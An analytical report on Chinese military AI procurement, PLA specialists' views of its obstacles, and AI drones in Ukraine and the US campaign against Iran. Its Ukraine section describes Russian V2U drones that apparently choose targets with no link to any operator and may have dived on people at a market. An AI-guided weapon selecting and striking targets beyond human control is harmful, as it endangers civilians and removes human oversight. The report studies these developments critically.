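Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but the purchases continue. For the most part, small firms supply software, components and cheap drones, while state companies still make the major weapons. This gives the PLA quicker access to civilian technology. It also makes American sanctions harder to apply, because most of the smaller suppliers are not on any US list.

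### What the PLA asked for

The tenders show more clearly than the award notices what a system is for. Many were for finding and tracking targets. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to combine satellite radar, optical images and video, to see through camouflage, and to estimate from drone pictures how badly a strike had damaged a building. Many others concerned the sea. PLA offices wanted AI to recognize submarines by their sound, help torpedoes home in on targets and produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. American submarines would be among the greatest threats to a Chinese fleet in a war over Taiwan, which probably explains the interest.

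Maritime requests are also among the hardest to interpret. A map of underwater temperatures helps with sonar, because differences in temperature bend sound, but fishing fleets and weather forecasters use such maps too. The researchers assumed a military purpose because the customer was the PLA. The wording of space requests was ambiguous as well. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for predicting a satellite's path may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

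Some tenders concern people's beliefs and behaviour. One was for a deepfake system that would gather video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages and replace the faces of people in videos. Another was for a simulation of how information spreads through social networks, including the structure of people's social circles. These requests show some of what the writing on cognitive warfare could mean in practice. Other tenders were for more mundane uses, such as weather prediction, translation from Ukrainian and cameras for base security.

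Offices also asked for systems that would analyse news, social media and business data to predict unrest or the course of international events. At least one tender linked this to planning by operational commanders. Such software could affect a crisis even without controlling weapons, by shaping what officers think another government is about to do.

Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The PLA seems to be buying many cheap experiments and expecting some to fail, which is a sensible way to learn about a new technology. But many tenders excluded companies less than three years old, which ruled out some of the newest AI firms. None of the tenders was for a major weapon system. Probasco and her co-authors do not claim that the projects worked or that any unit adopted the results.

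### DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama

The best-known early case of Chinese military work on a large language model is ChatBIT, described in a research paper that Reuters reported on in November 2024. According to Reuters, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, built it by adapting Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta. ChatBIT answered questions on military subjects and was meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. The researchers trained it further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue and gave no indication that a unit was using it. Meta said the use was unauthorized and violated its terms, but it had little means of enforcing them because anyone could download the model.

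By 2025 PLA offices were asking for Chinese models by name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes tenders for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training range for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for DeepSeek systems to command a group of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

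DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a contractor can install one without the company's help. A tender that names a DeepSeek model is therefore poor evidence that the company works for the PLA, but it does show that progress in civilian AI reaches the military quickly and cheaply.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but the cases they describe are mostly requests. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* comes closer to showing adoption. It found that private companies lead state ones in winning PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, and that pilots of some systems are under way. Commanders are still a long way from relying on these models in combat, and drafting documents is much easier than commanding drones.

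### Nvidia chips in military laboratories

Large models need powerful chips, and the best chips are American. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. According to McFaul and Bresnick, the laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, presumably to predict how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Llama, an American model, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own larger model.

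In June 2026 the corporate data company WireScreen published a larger collection in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen analyst John Costello examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named a particular chip model. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia had made the A800 and H800 to comply with the first US ban, which they did until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023.

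The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Cyberspace Force, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and the National University of Defense Technology. The institute and the university were already on the US Entity List of organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, which relays a New York Times investigation, also lists units that work on war games and on simulations of nuclear explosions.

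Some of the 177 records for the A100 may predate the ban, since the collection begins in 2019. A record can also be a tender that drew no acceptable bid, and WireScreen found failed tenders and supply shortages. WireScreen sells the kind of data its report relies on, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But the report documents completed deals as well as requests. In the largest deal, the National University of Defense Technology awarded the distributor Digital China a contract worth about $55 million for a computing cluster of 474 machines. That is about a tenth of the value of all the priced contracts in CSET's 2025 study, so a few large purchases can matter more than hundreds of small ones.

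The PLA can rent computing time instead of buying chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force signed a deal worth about $2.8 million to rent it from Paratera, a commercial provider. The chips can stay in a civilian data centre while the military sends its work to them, so there is no shipment for customs officers to stop.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. His argument has some merit, since many tenders require Chinese technology and Beijing is pressing its AI companies to use it. But Chinese chips still trail those of Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to a US congressional commission cited in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Engineers who need results this year may therefore prefer the better-performing chips despite the political risk.

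It is harder to establish what the chips have done for the PLA. *Nvidia Chips Used at Chinese Lab Studying Taiwan Invasion, NYT Journalist Says* (The Intellectualist, 2026) relays a claim by the New York Times reporter Paul Mozur that Nvidia chips have been used at Zhejiang Lab, an institution with military ties, and that its researchers have studied scenarios for an invasion of Taiwan. This does not establish that they used the chips for those studies, and such a laboratory would have plenty of other uses for them.

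### Parades, exercises and trials

China displayed unmanned weapons prominently in its military parade in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets. The parade is strong evidence of the leadership's priorities and of industry's ability to build the hardware. It provides very little evidence of how autonomous the weapons are, because a combat aircraft on a trailer looks the same whether its software can choose a manoeuvre or only follow a route.

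On 13 July 2025, Chinese television showed the PLA's 76th Group Army using "robot wolves" in an exercise, according to Morris and Gao in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter on Chinese military affairs. These four-legged robots weigh 70 kilograms and can carry a rifle or reconnaissance equipment. They crossed rough ground with infantry and took part in a mock assault. The exercise used real soldiers and robots, but television crews film what a unit wants to show. An armed robot is also not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a soldier may aim and fire it by remote control.

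The PLA's humanoid robots are much further from use. Three days before the exercise, PLA Daily set out a plan to start them in support roles and eventually give them full autonomy in combat. It called for robots that obey humans and distinguish soldiers from civilians, and for human verification before an attack in some situations, though apparently not all. Other Chinese military writers doubt that the batteries, movement and algorithms are good enough.

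Air combat is one of the more plausible uses for machine decision-making, because a dogfight follows known physics and has a clear winner. The Institute of Automation holds patents on air-combat algorithms. In 2021 PLA Daily described how an AI opponent had "shot down" Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot, in a simulator. A simulator gives the program clean information about both aircraft, which it would not have in a real fight. The episode is evidence that the Air Force trained pilots against AI, but not that AI flies its fighters in combat.

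Simulated commanders are at a similar stage. In 2024 engineers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College described a virtual commander that replaces the human commander in large computer war games. It can run a campaign many times without tiring a staff of officers. The engineers kept it in the laboratory and gave it no real forces to command, which fits the party's insistence on controlling the army. Beijing Magicode, a private company that won three contracts in CSET's sample, advertises that several branches of the PLA train and play war games on its AI-enabled simulation platforms. If the advertising is accurate, the PLA regularly uses this AI, but only for practice.

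### Drone swarms from tender to unit

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another so that a few people can direct many machines. In combat, the drones have to share what they detect, divide up targets and rearrange themselves when the enemy destroys some of them or jams their radios. A drone light show isn't necessarily a swarm, because each drone can follow a route programmed beforehand.

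The PLA invested heavily in swarming before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In one of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues read, an office wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other tenders were for ways to pass data within swarms that mix different kinds of machine. This is one of the hardest parts of swarming, and the tenders suggest that the PLA did not yet have a satisfactory solution in 2023 and 2024.

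Beijing University of Technology then won a contract for a "proof-of-concept prototype" of navigation hardware for a swarm. Harbin Engineering University, one of the Seven Sons, won another for a model that would let a swarm of underwater vehicles reorganize its mission. Both are clearly development work. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for city fighting, possibly in Taiwan. That research is also clearly development work, and it would let drones attack with very little human oversight.

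In July 2025 the state arms company Norinco held a public live-fire display in Inner Mongolia that included vehicle-mounted swarm launchers. Morris and Gao think it was aimed partly at foreign customers, so it may show more about what Norinco wants to sell than about what the PLA has bought. CETC now claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. Its engineers told Chinese state television in 2026 that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal" and without human control, which would make them hard to stop by jamming.

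The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds CETC's claim somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies have made similar ones. That is weak support, since those companies also have products to sell. A better test would be a flight against jamming that CETC did not control, or repeated use by an ordinary military unit.

None of these sources identifies a PLA unit that operates a swarm as part of its regular duties. Such a unit may exist in secret, and with so many tenders and suppliers it would not be surprising if one appeared soon. By contrast, the TB-001 drone is known to be in service because the Rocket Force has used it near Japan and Taiwan, where others can see it, though this does not show how much AI it carries. Public evidence therefore places Chinese swarms at the demonstration stage and does not confirm a combat capability.

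### How far the Pentagon agrees

The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on the PLA called China's recent military build-up "historic", according to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025). This matches the general direction of the purchasing records, but a build-up of ships and missiles would fit the same description even without any AI.

The 2024 edition is more specific, describing the PLA's "core operational concept" as using AI and networks to find weak points in an enemy's forces and strike them precisely. The tenders for combining sensor data and tracking American ships fit this description well. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Probasco and colleagues chose which tenders to study using a list of functions that the Pentagon had already identified as important to that concept. The large number of these requests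 is still independent evidence, since PLA offices wrote the tenders for Chinese suppliers and had no reason to confirm an American theory.

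## Chinese specialists on what holds their military back

PLA offices have asked suppliers for better data, sensors and communications, and Chinese specialists explain why the PLA needs them in journals written for their peers. These officers, arms-industry engineers and academics mostly want China to adopt military AI quickly, but they also complain about missing data, jammed drones and software that nobody can explain.

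### Three reviews of the journals

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), from CSET, is the earliest of three foreign reviews of this writing. It covers 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 and sorts their arguments by how the writers expected AI to change military power and strategic stability. The writers were optimistic about using machine learning to find, track and strike targets. According to the review, the PLA was short of data, advanced chips, and staff with the right technical knowledge and security clearances.

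For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, also from CSET, Sam Bresnick searched China's largest academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired a term for AI with one for weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. Bresnick discarded the irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 articles in full and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, arms-industry researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12.

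This sample is probably more pessimistic than the literature as a whole, because the search terms favoured writers on deterrence and stability, who have reason to discuss what could go wrong. Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA lacked it, because Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticizing the army openly. This inference is reasonable, but an engineer might also recommend better sensors for an army whose sensors are already good.

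*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study published in *International Affairs* in 2025, goes back much further. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in the same database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The study reviewed each article and used software to count words and find those that appeared next to "USA". The counts measure how much attention Chinese writers pay to the United States, but the findings about their opinions depend on the review of the articles.

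All three samples end by 2022, before large language models became widely used. Wang and colleagues' RAND review covers January 2024 to July 2025 and can be used to check which complaints lasted.

### Data, sensors and networks

China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so the PLA has very little combat data for training software. Much of its data comes from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of battle. A program that learned to recognize vehicles on a Chinese training ground might fail against an enemy who uses decoys and smoke. Some writers doubted that fighting a war would solve the problem, because confusion and deception make it hard to label battle data correctly.

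The PLA also has trouble using the data it has. According to CSET's 2024 review, authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Units share data poorly as well, so engineers training a ship-recognition program may never see another unit's good drone footage of ships.

Later evidence confirms the shortage of data. Wang and colleagues found that researchers still complained of too little real data, especially for underwater work and complex air combat. Lim counted 71 PLA Daily articles linking AI to data quality in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. Articles in the newspaper warned that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, Foreign Affairs, 2026) adds that military AI needs data not readily available online, such as the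 electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. The PLA lacks many of these data sets.

Chinese researchers are trying to fill the gap with artificial data. Nouwens describes simulation as a way both to train soldiers who have never fought and to produce data for a future "command brain". FPRI also describes AI war games as China's substitute for combat experience. But a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect, so software trained against it may learn their assumptions about American tactics and fail when the Americans do something else.

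Even well-trained software needs good sensors. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that domestic firms make many kinds of sensors, but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. Other specialists cited in CSET's 2024 review described weak underwater sensors and difficulty telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. In a war over Taiwan, a targeting system with these faults could miss a submarine or target a merchant ship. Some writers wanted to make up for poor quality by deploying vast numbers of sensors under the sea and in orbit.

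Writers complained that ships, aircraft and vehicles often could not send their data to a processing centre in real time, so a headquarters might plan with outdated information about the battle. Drone video needs a lot of bandwidth, and an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its ground station. Long-range links barely work underwater. A swarm needs a more complex network than a single remote-controlled drone does.

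Some writers recommended greater autonomy as a remedy for poor communications, since a drone that makes its own decisions can carry on after losing contact. The PLA therefore has a practical reason to reduce human control, despite its newspaper's statements about the commander's final authority.

The PLA has since worked on its networks, creating the Information Support Force in April 2024 to plan and run the network information system. State television reported in January 2026 that researchers from the National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. This is progress in coordination, but Wang and colleagues still describe communications as a significant challenge. In PLA publications up to July 2025, they found conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the cycle from observation to action, but no concrete applications.

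### Testing, security and trust

Chinese specialists covered in CSET's 2024 review complained that the PLA lacked common standards for testing intelligent weapons, and that tests were expensive and sometimes dangerous. Without common standards, two arms companies can deliver systems that each work but cannot exchange data. The specialists also thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. A drone that works well alone may fail in a swarm, so engineers have to test it in both settings.

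Later evidence about testing is sparse. Xi's July 2026 call for rigorous testing suggests that the problem remained, though he might have called for it even if the army already tested well.

The software is also open to attack. An enemy could use an adversarial example, an input designed to cause an error, such as a slightly altered image that makes a program mistake a missile launcher for a lorry. It could also tamper with the training data months earlier so that the program never learns to recognize the launcher. Chinese writers worried that the PLA might not know whether an enemy had already entered its networks.

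Many of the specialists also called machine learning a "black box", because even the engineers who build a program often cannot explain how it reached its answer. An officer who receives an unexplained recommendation to fire can check it and lose the time the software was supposed to save, or accept it and perhaps act on a mistake. The specialists feared both that soldiers would distrust such systems and that they would rely on them too much.

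Later writing confirms these worries and adds to them. Takagi reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) and found that the newspaper acknowledged malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation but remained committed to AI. Wang and colleagues report that by 2025 PLA authors were also writing about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Other PLA authors warned of "information cocoons", in which an officer considers only the explanations that the software offers. Researchers at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for rating the vulnerability of the PLA's AI systems.

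### Staff and computing power

The 2024 CSET review left out staffing, but newer sources support what the 2020 review found. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that officers must learn to ask AI models the right questions and understand the models' limits, because a model cannot take responsibility for what happens. The PLA has long criticized its officers for the "five incapables," meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Software might help such officers, but they may miss its mistakes, as may the inexperienced commanders left by the purges.

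The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) describes a Chinese article that criticized some units for neglecting specialist training and others for keeping new equipment locked away as "treasured assets". The Chinese article did not indicate how common this was.

In June 2025 the PLA announced a university for the Information Support Force, with majors that include big data and intelligent vision. It should produce more technical officers, but it is an upgrade of an existing college at the National University of Defense Technology. Training may not be enough. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making could limit its use of decision-support systems. Officers who must wait for approval from above gain little from a system that produces a plan in seconds.

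A shortage of computing power would mean weaker models and slower analysis, and a headquarters could be unable to process all its drone video in time. The shortage has eased somewhat. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's Chinese-made chips, according to War on the Rocks, but the company is still so short of computing power that it prefers state-backed investors who can provide it. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to Foreign Affairs.

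Those national figures probably overstate the PLA's own shortage of computing power. A military laboratory needs far less of it than a company training a leading model, and procurement records show PLA institutions buying Nvidia chips despite the American ban. The shortage may limit the civilian models that the PLA can borrow more than it limits its laboratories' ability to use them.

### The belief that the United States is ahead

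Most experts in CSET's 2024 review thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers from a laboratory at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Sam Bresnick considered somewhat exaggerated. In a podcast interview, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), he added that some of the experts thought the gap was growing.

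Chinese concern about falling behind predates the Third Offset. In the earliest article in the Lancaster study, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described American progress in military decision-support systems and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and the articles name it more often than all other countries combined. Two writers in 2017 thought China was also behind Russia and Israel in putting AI to practical use.

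Chinese writers may also overrate the Americans. CSET's 2020 review found that they sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment and weapons. The review compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. That belief helped justify a large American build-up.

The belief in an American lead is still partly right in 2026. *China's AI Arsenal* says the US military has advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but expects the PLA's quick, cheap experiments to keep the gap narrow. China's open models trail the best American ones by roughly three to seven months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Armies take years to adopt new software, so a lead of a few months matters little unless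 the US military is also quicker to use it. Bresnick thinks it is "pretty much impossible" to tell which military is ahead overall.

Chinese planners have a reason to hurry because they believe they are behind. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA's war-gaming specialist, argued in 2016 that an army can catch up in mechanization by buying equipment and in informatization by taking time. Hu warned that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up". If Hu is right, China could be worse off spending another year on testing than fielding a flawed system.

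Some writers in the Lancaster study reasoned this way, calling military AI "necessary" for armies despite doubts about its safety and reliability. The study itself warns that states may shorten the testing of AI weapons to gain an advantage and deploy them before they understand the effects. If this appears to succeed, other states will copy it, and everyone will be less safe without anyone keeping the lead. PLA Daily again urged faster adoption in April 2026, after the United States used AI in its war with Iran (Liu, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, 2026).

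None of this shows that the PLA has skipped tests. Bresnick began the 2024 review partly because Americans kept saying that China would cut corners to catch up, and none of them could produce an official document or authoritative research to support the claim. A country that is behind can also wait and learn from the leader's mistakes. In 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo criticized hasty adoption, warning that AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such caution was rare in the Lancaster sample, where most authors wanted urgent action.

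### Whether the authors exaggerate

Many of these authors would benefit if the government believed that China was behind, so their general claims to that effect deserve some suspicion. The sensor alliance's vice chairman wanted an industrial policy to fund companies that develop sensor materials. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI, worked for CETC, one of the PLA's main suppliers. CSET's 2020 review found that experts frequently used the American lead to argue for faster research and investment.

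The criticism is less likely to be an attempt to fool foreigners. Dong, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that reports of PLA weaknesses might calm neighbours' fears of a "China threat". But Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army intelligence officer who wrote *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), told a US congressional commission that China rarely publishes such bad news in English. According to Blasko, PLA units probably study the Chinese-language criticism in compulsory political training, so false complaints would also mislead China's own officers and engineers. Bresnick also had great difficulty finding most of the journal articles online, which would make them a poor way to reach foreign readers.

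The complaints are also specific, and writers at naval academies, missile institutes, electronics companies and universities have made them over many years. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers read one another and follow American debates closely. Worries about unexplainable software are common in the Pentagon too, and some Chinese writers may have adopted them. Complaints about paper records or the quality of Chinese sensors are more convincing because nobody would copy them from an American report.

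Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, recommend comparing what the PLA writes about itself with what it does. On the weaknesses Chinese specialists describe, the two mostly match. The PLA has paid for work on sensors and communications, reorganized its networks and set up a university to train technical officers, and it is unlikely to have spent that much to support a false story. The specialists could still be honest but out of date. Many have no access to secret projects, and those who know of a breakthrough are unlikely to describe it in a journal.

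## AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the lessons China draws

The PLA has not fought a recent war in which it could test its software, so Chinese officers study other countries' wars. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has been trying to build drones that keep working after their pilots lose contact with them. The United States used AI to find targets and plan strikes in an air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Unlike exercises and parades, both wars involve an enemy who fights back, but governments and manufacturers control much of what outsiders learn about either war.

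### Russia's AI department and drone forces

Russia's defence ministry set up an AI department in 2021, according to *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, from the British defence research institute RUSI. In August 2022 the department's head, Vasily Yelistratov, said that feedback from soldiers in Ukraine was making weapons "more efficient and smarter", according to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). He has also claimed that all Russian weapons contain AI. Such statements are not very informative, because Russian officials often equate "automation", which includes remote control, with "intellectualization", which means machine learning.

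Volunteers and private companies wrote much of the software that Russian troops now use. One example is Glaz/Groza, whose developer remains unknown. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how a drone pilot marks a target with a crosshair and one click. The Glaz program works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates how the gun crew should aim. When the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and Groza computes a correction. The process takes minutes, while manual methods and voice reports could take hours. Most of it is ordinary ballistics, so faster strikes do not necessarily mean an army is using AI.

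The ministry later copied the volunteers. In August 2024 it created the Rubicon centre, both an elite drone unit and a school, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Rubicon's pilots targeted the antennas, satellite terminals and supply lines that Ukrainian drone teams depend on, then taught their methods to other units at the front. In 2025 Russia made its drone troops a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. A central command oversees the branch's development, purchasing, training and deployment, according to *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization* (Parfonov, 2026). The branch's deputy head, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, says that drones carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions.

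Russia is also turning these missions into training data. In mid-2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict on Ukraine. A later ministry video, which CSIS considers probable propaganda, showed a system that stores each pilot's footage under a personal number, so that instructors can follow the pilot's progress and engineers can train AI on the results. In early 2025 Russian military scholars wrote that their army still had no full system for managing its drones and was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine.

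### Jamming and machine vision

An ordinary attack drone sends video by radio to a pilot, who steers it into the target. A jammer drowns out that signal, so the drone often fails in the last stretch of its flight, when it needs the most precise steering. Jamming satellite navigation can also leave a drone unable to find its position.

Machine vision is one remedy for jamming. The pilot picks an object on the screen, and the software memorizes its appearance and steers the drone toward it, even if the object moves or the radio link fails. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that a person still chooses the target for such drones. A more ambitious program would search for targets itself, so the drone would not need a pilot after launch. Such a program becomes more attractive to armies as jamming improves.

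Fibre-optic cable is a simpler remedy for jamming. The drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, and the pilot steers through it, so radio jammers have no effect. The cable adds weight and limits range, but it works with existing technology. Russia developed these drones alongside machine vision, probably so that it would not have to wait for the software to mature. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025. The cameras on small drones could not recognize a target 500 metres away, and the software had trouble following moving targets. In June 2025 ISW concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale.

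### What the Russian drones do

The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it. Combat evidence suggests that it is much less autonomous than its maker, ZALA Aero, has claimed. ZALA has said that it can locate and destroy a target without human guidance. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that a feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. In the attacks Bondar describes, a separate reconnaissance drone finds the target and people on the ground select it.

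ZALA also credits the Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, the Magura V7. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. They may be wrong, since the video can't show whether a person or software was steering, but ZALA has products to sell and has published little about how its software works.

The Molniya is much cruder and probably matters more. Volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and the state then paid for mass production. After the operator locks onto a target, the drone's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background and continues the attack if jamming cuts the link, but it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s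 and 400 Lancets.

Bondar says all Molniya models in mass production now have basic AI functions. If so, Russia has put machine vision into very large numbers of drones since ISW's assessment, though ISW would not count a drone that only follows a chosen target as fully AI-enabled. Bondar's account of the guidance relies largely on Russian media. The launch figures also do not show how often the software, rather than the pilot, finished an attack.

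Russia's V2U drone is the best candidate for a true autonomous weapon. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Recovered examples contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI programs, along with a good camera, a laser rangefinder and a 128-gigabyte drive. Ukrainian military intelligence believes the drone compares the ground below with images stored on the drive, which would let it navigate without satellites. The agency also says the V2U can search for and select its own targets.

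Sources differ on how the drone recognizes objects. ISW reported that it classifies what it detects. Bondar writes that the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection network, but describes it as picking out vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion.

V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, through which a pilot could fly them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other external link, so nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch. Bondar therefore concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. The missing modem alone does not prove full autonomy, since a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need one either, but together with the onboard computer and the detection software it is strong evidence.

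The evidence that V2Us work as a swarm is weaker. In May 2025 seven of them attacked Velykyi Burluk, a settlement in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected captured V2Us, reported that the seven drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. Their wings were painted different colours, which Beskrestnov thinks helped them identify one another. But V2Us recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so a person may have chosen the target.

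If the drones did choose their own targets, Long War Journal suggests that either their software could not tell civilian from military targets or someone had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate ones. Neither explanation fits the common assurance that a machine will select only what its commanders intend.

There is less evidence for the claims made about other drones. Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone, advertised an AI-assisted workstation for the pilot and drew up plans for swarms. Ukrainian specialists found no advanced onboard computer in the Orions they examined, and Ukrainian soldiers whom CSIS interviewed could not confirm that Russia had ever used such swarms.

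Ukrainian claims about Russian AI may also be exaggerated. Tom's Hardware reported a Ukrainian officer's claim that the MS001, a new version of the long-range Shahed drone, identifies targets by itself. Ukraine has recovered a Jetson computer from a Shahed, so the hardware could support such software. But even UNITED24 Media, an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government, acknowledged that it was still unconfirmed whether an upgraded Shahed used AI to change course or evade air defences.

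### Chips and staff

To find out where Russia gets its hardware, Bondar used a Ukrainian database of parts from captured and destroyed weapons. The database listed 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total.

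These figures understate China's importance because they count parts by where the manufacturer is headquartered, not by who sold them. Exports of electronics from Western countries to Russia fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. China became Russia's main route for obtaining other countries' chips. It also makes many of the less sophisticated parts, including the V2U's motor and batteries.

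Sanctions have done little to keep small computers out of Russian drones, but they do more to stop Russia from training large models, which takes thousands of powerful chips in data centres. Despite Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world through AI, Russia's national strategy does not call for competing with the United States and China on the most advanced AI. Russian developers adapt models that others have published, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. The strategy puts Russia's computing capacity at 0.073 exaflops and sets a target of one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030.

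Russia is also short of skilled people. Many IT specialists and scientists left after the invasion. Russian universities produced 3,048 AI specialists in 2022, and the government wants 15,500 a year by 2030. The state research institutes that design command systems are better at missiles than at software. According to CSIS, they still collect users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires. This helps explain why a volunteer program such as Glaz/Groza reached the troops while official command systems stalled.

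### The American campaign against Iran

The United States had far more computing power and far better access to intelligence. Its main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven and combines data from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons for attacking them.

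Maven reportedly also used Claude, the American company Anthropic's language model. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude was one part of a much larger system.

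Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI tools had reduced work that once took hours or days to seconds. He promised that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, but did not name the systems, according to DefenseScoop. PLA Daily prints similar promises about commanders. Neither promise sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, so a decision made after two minutes would satisfy both.

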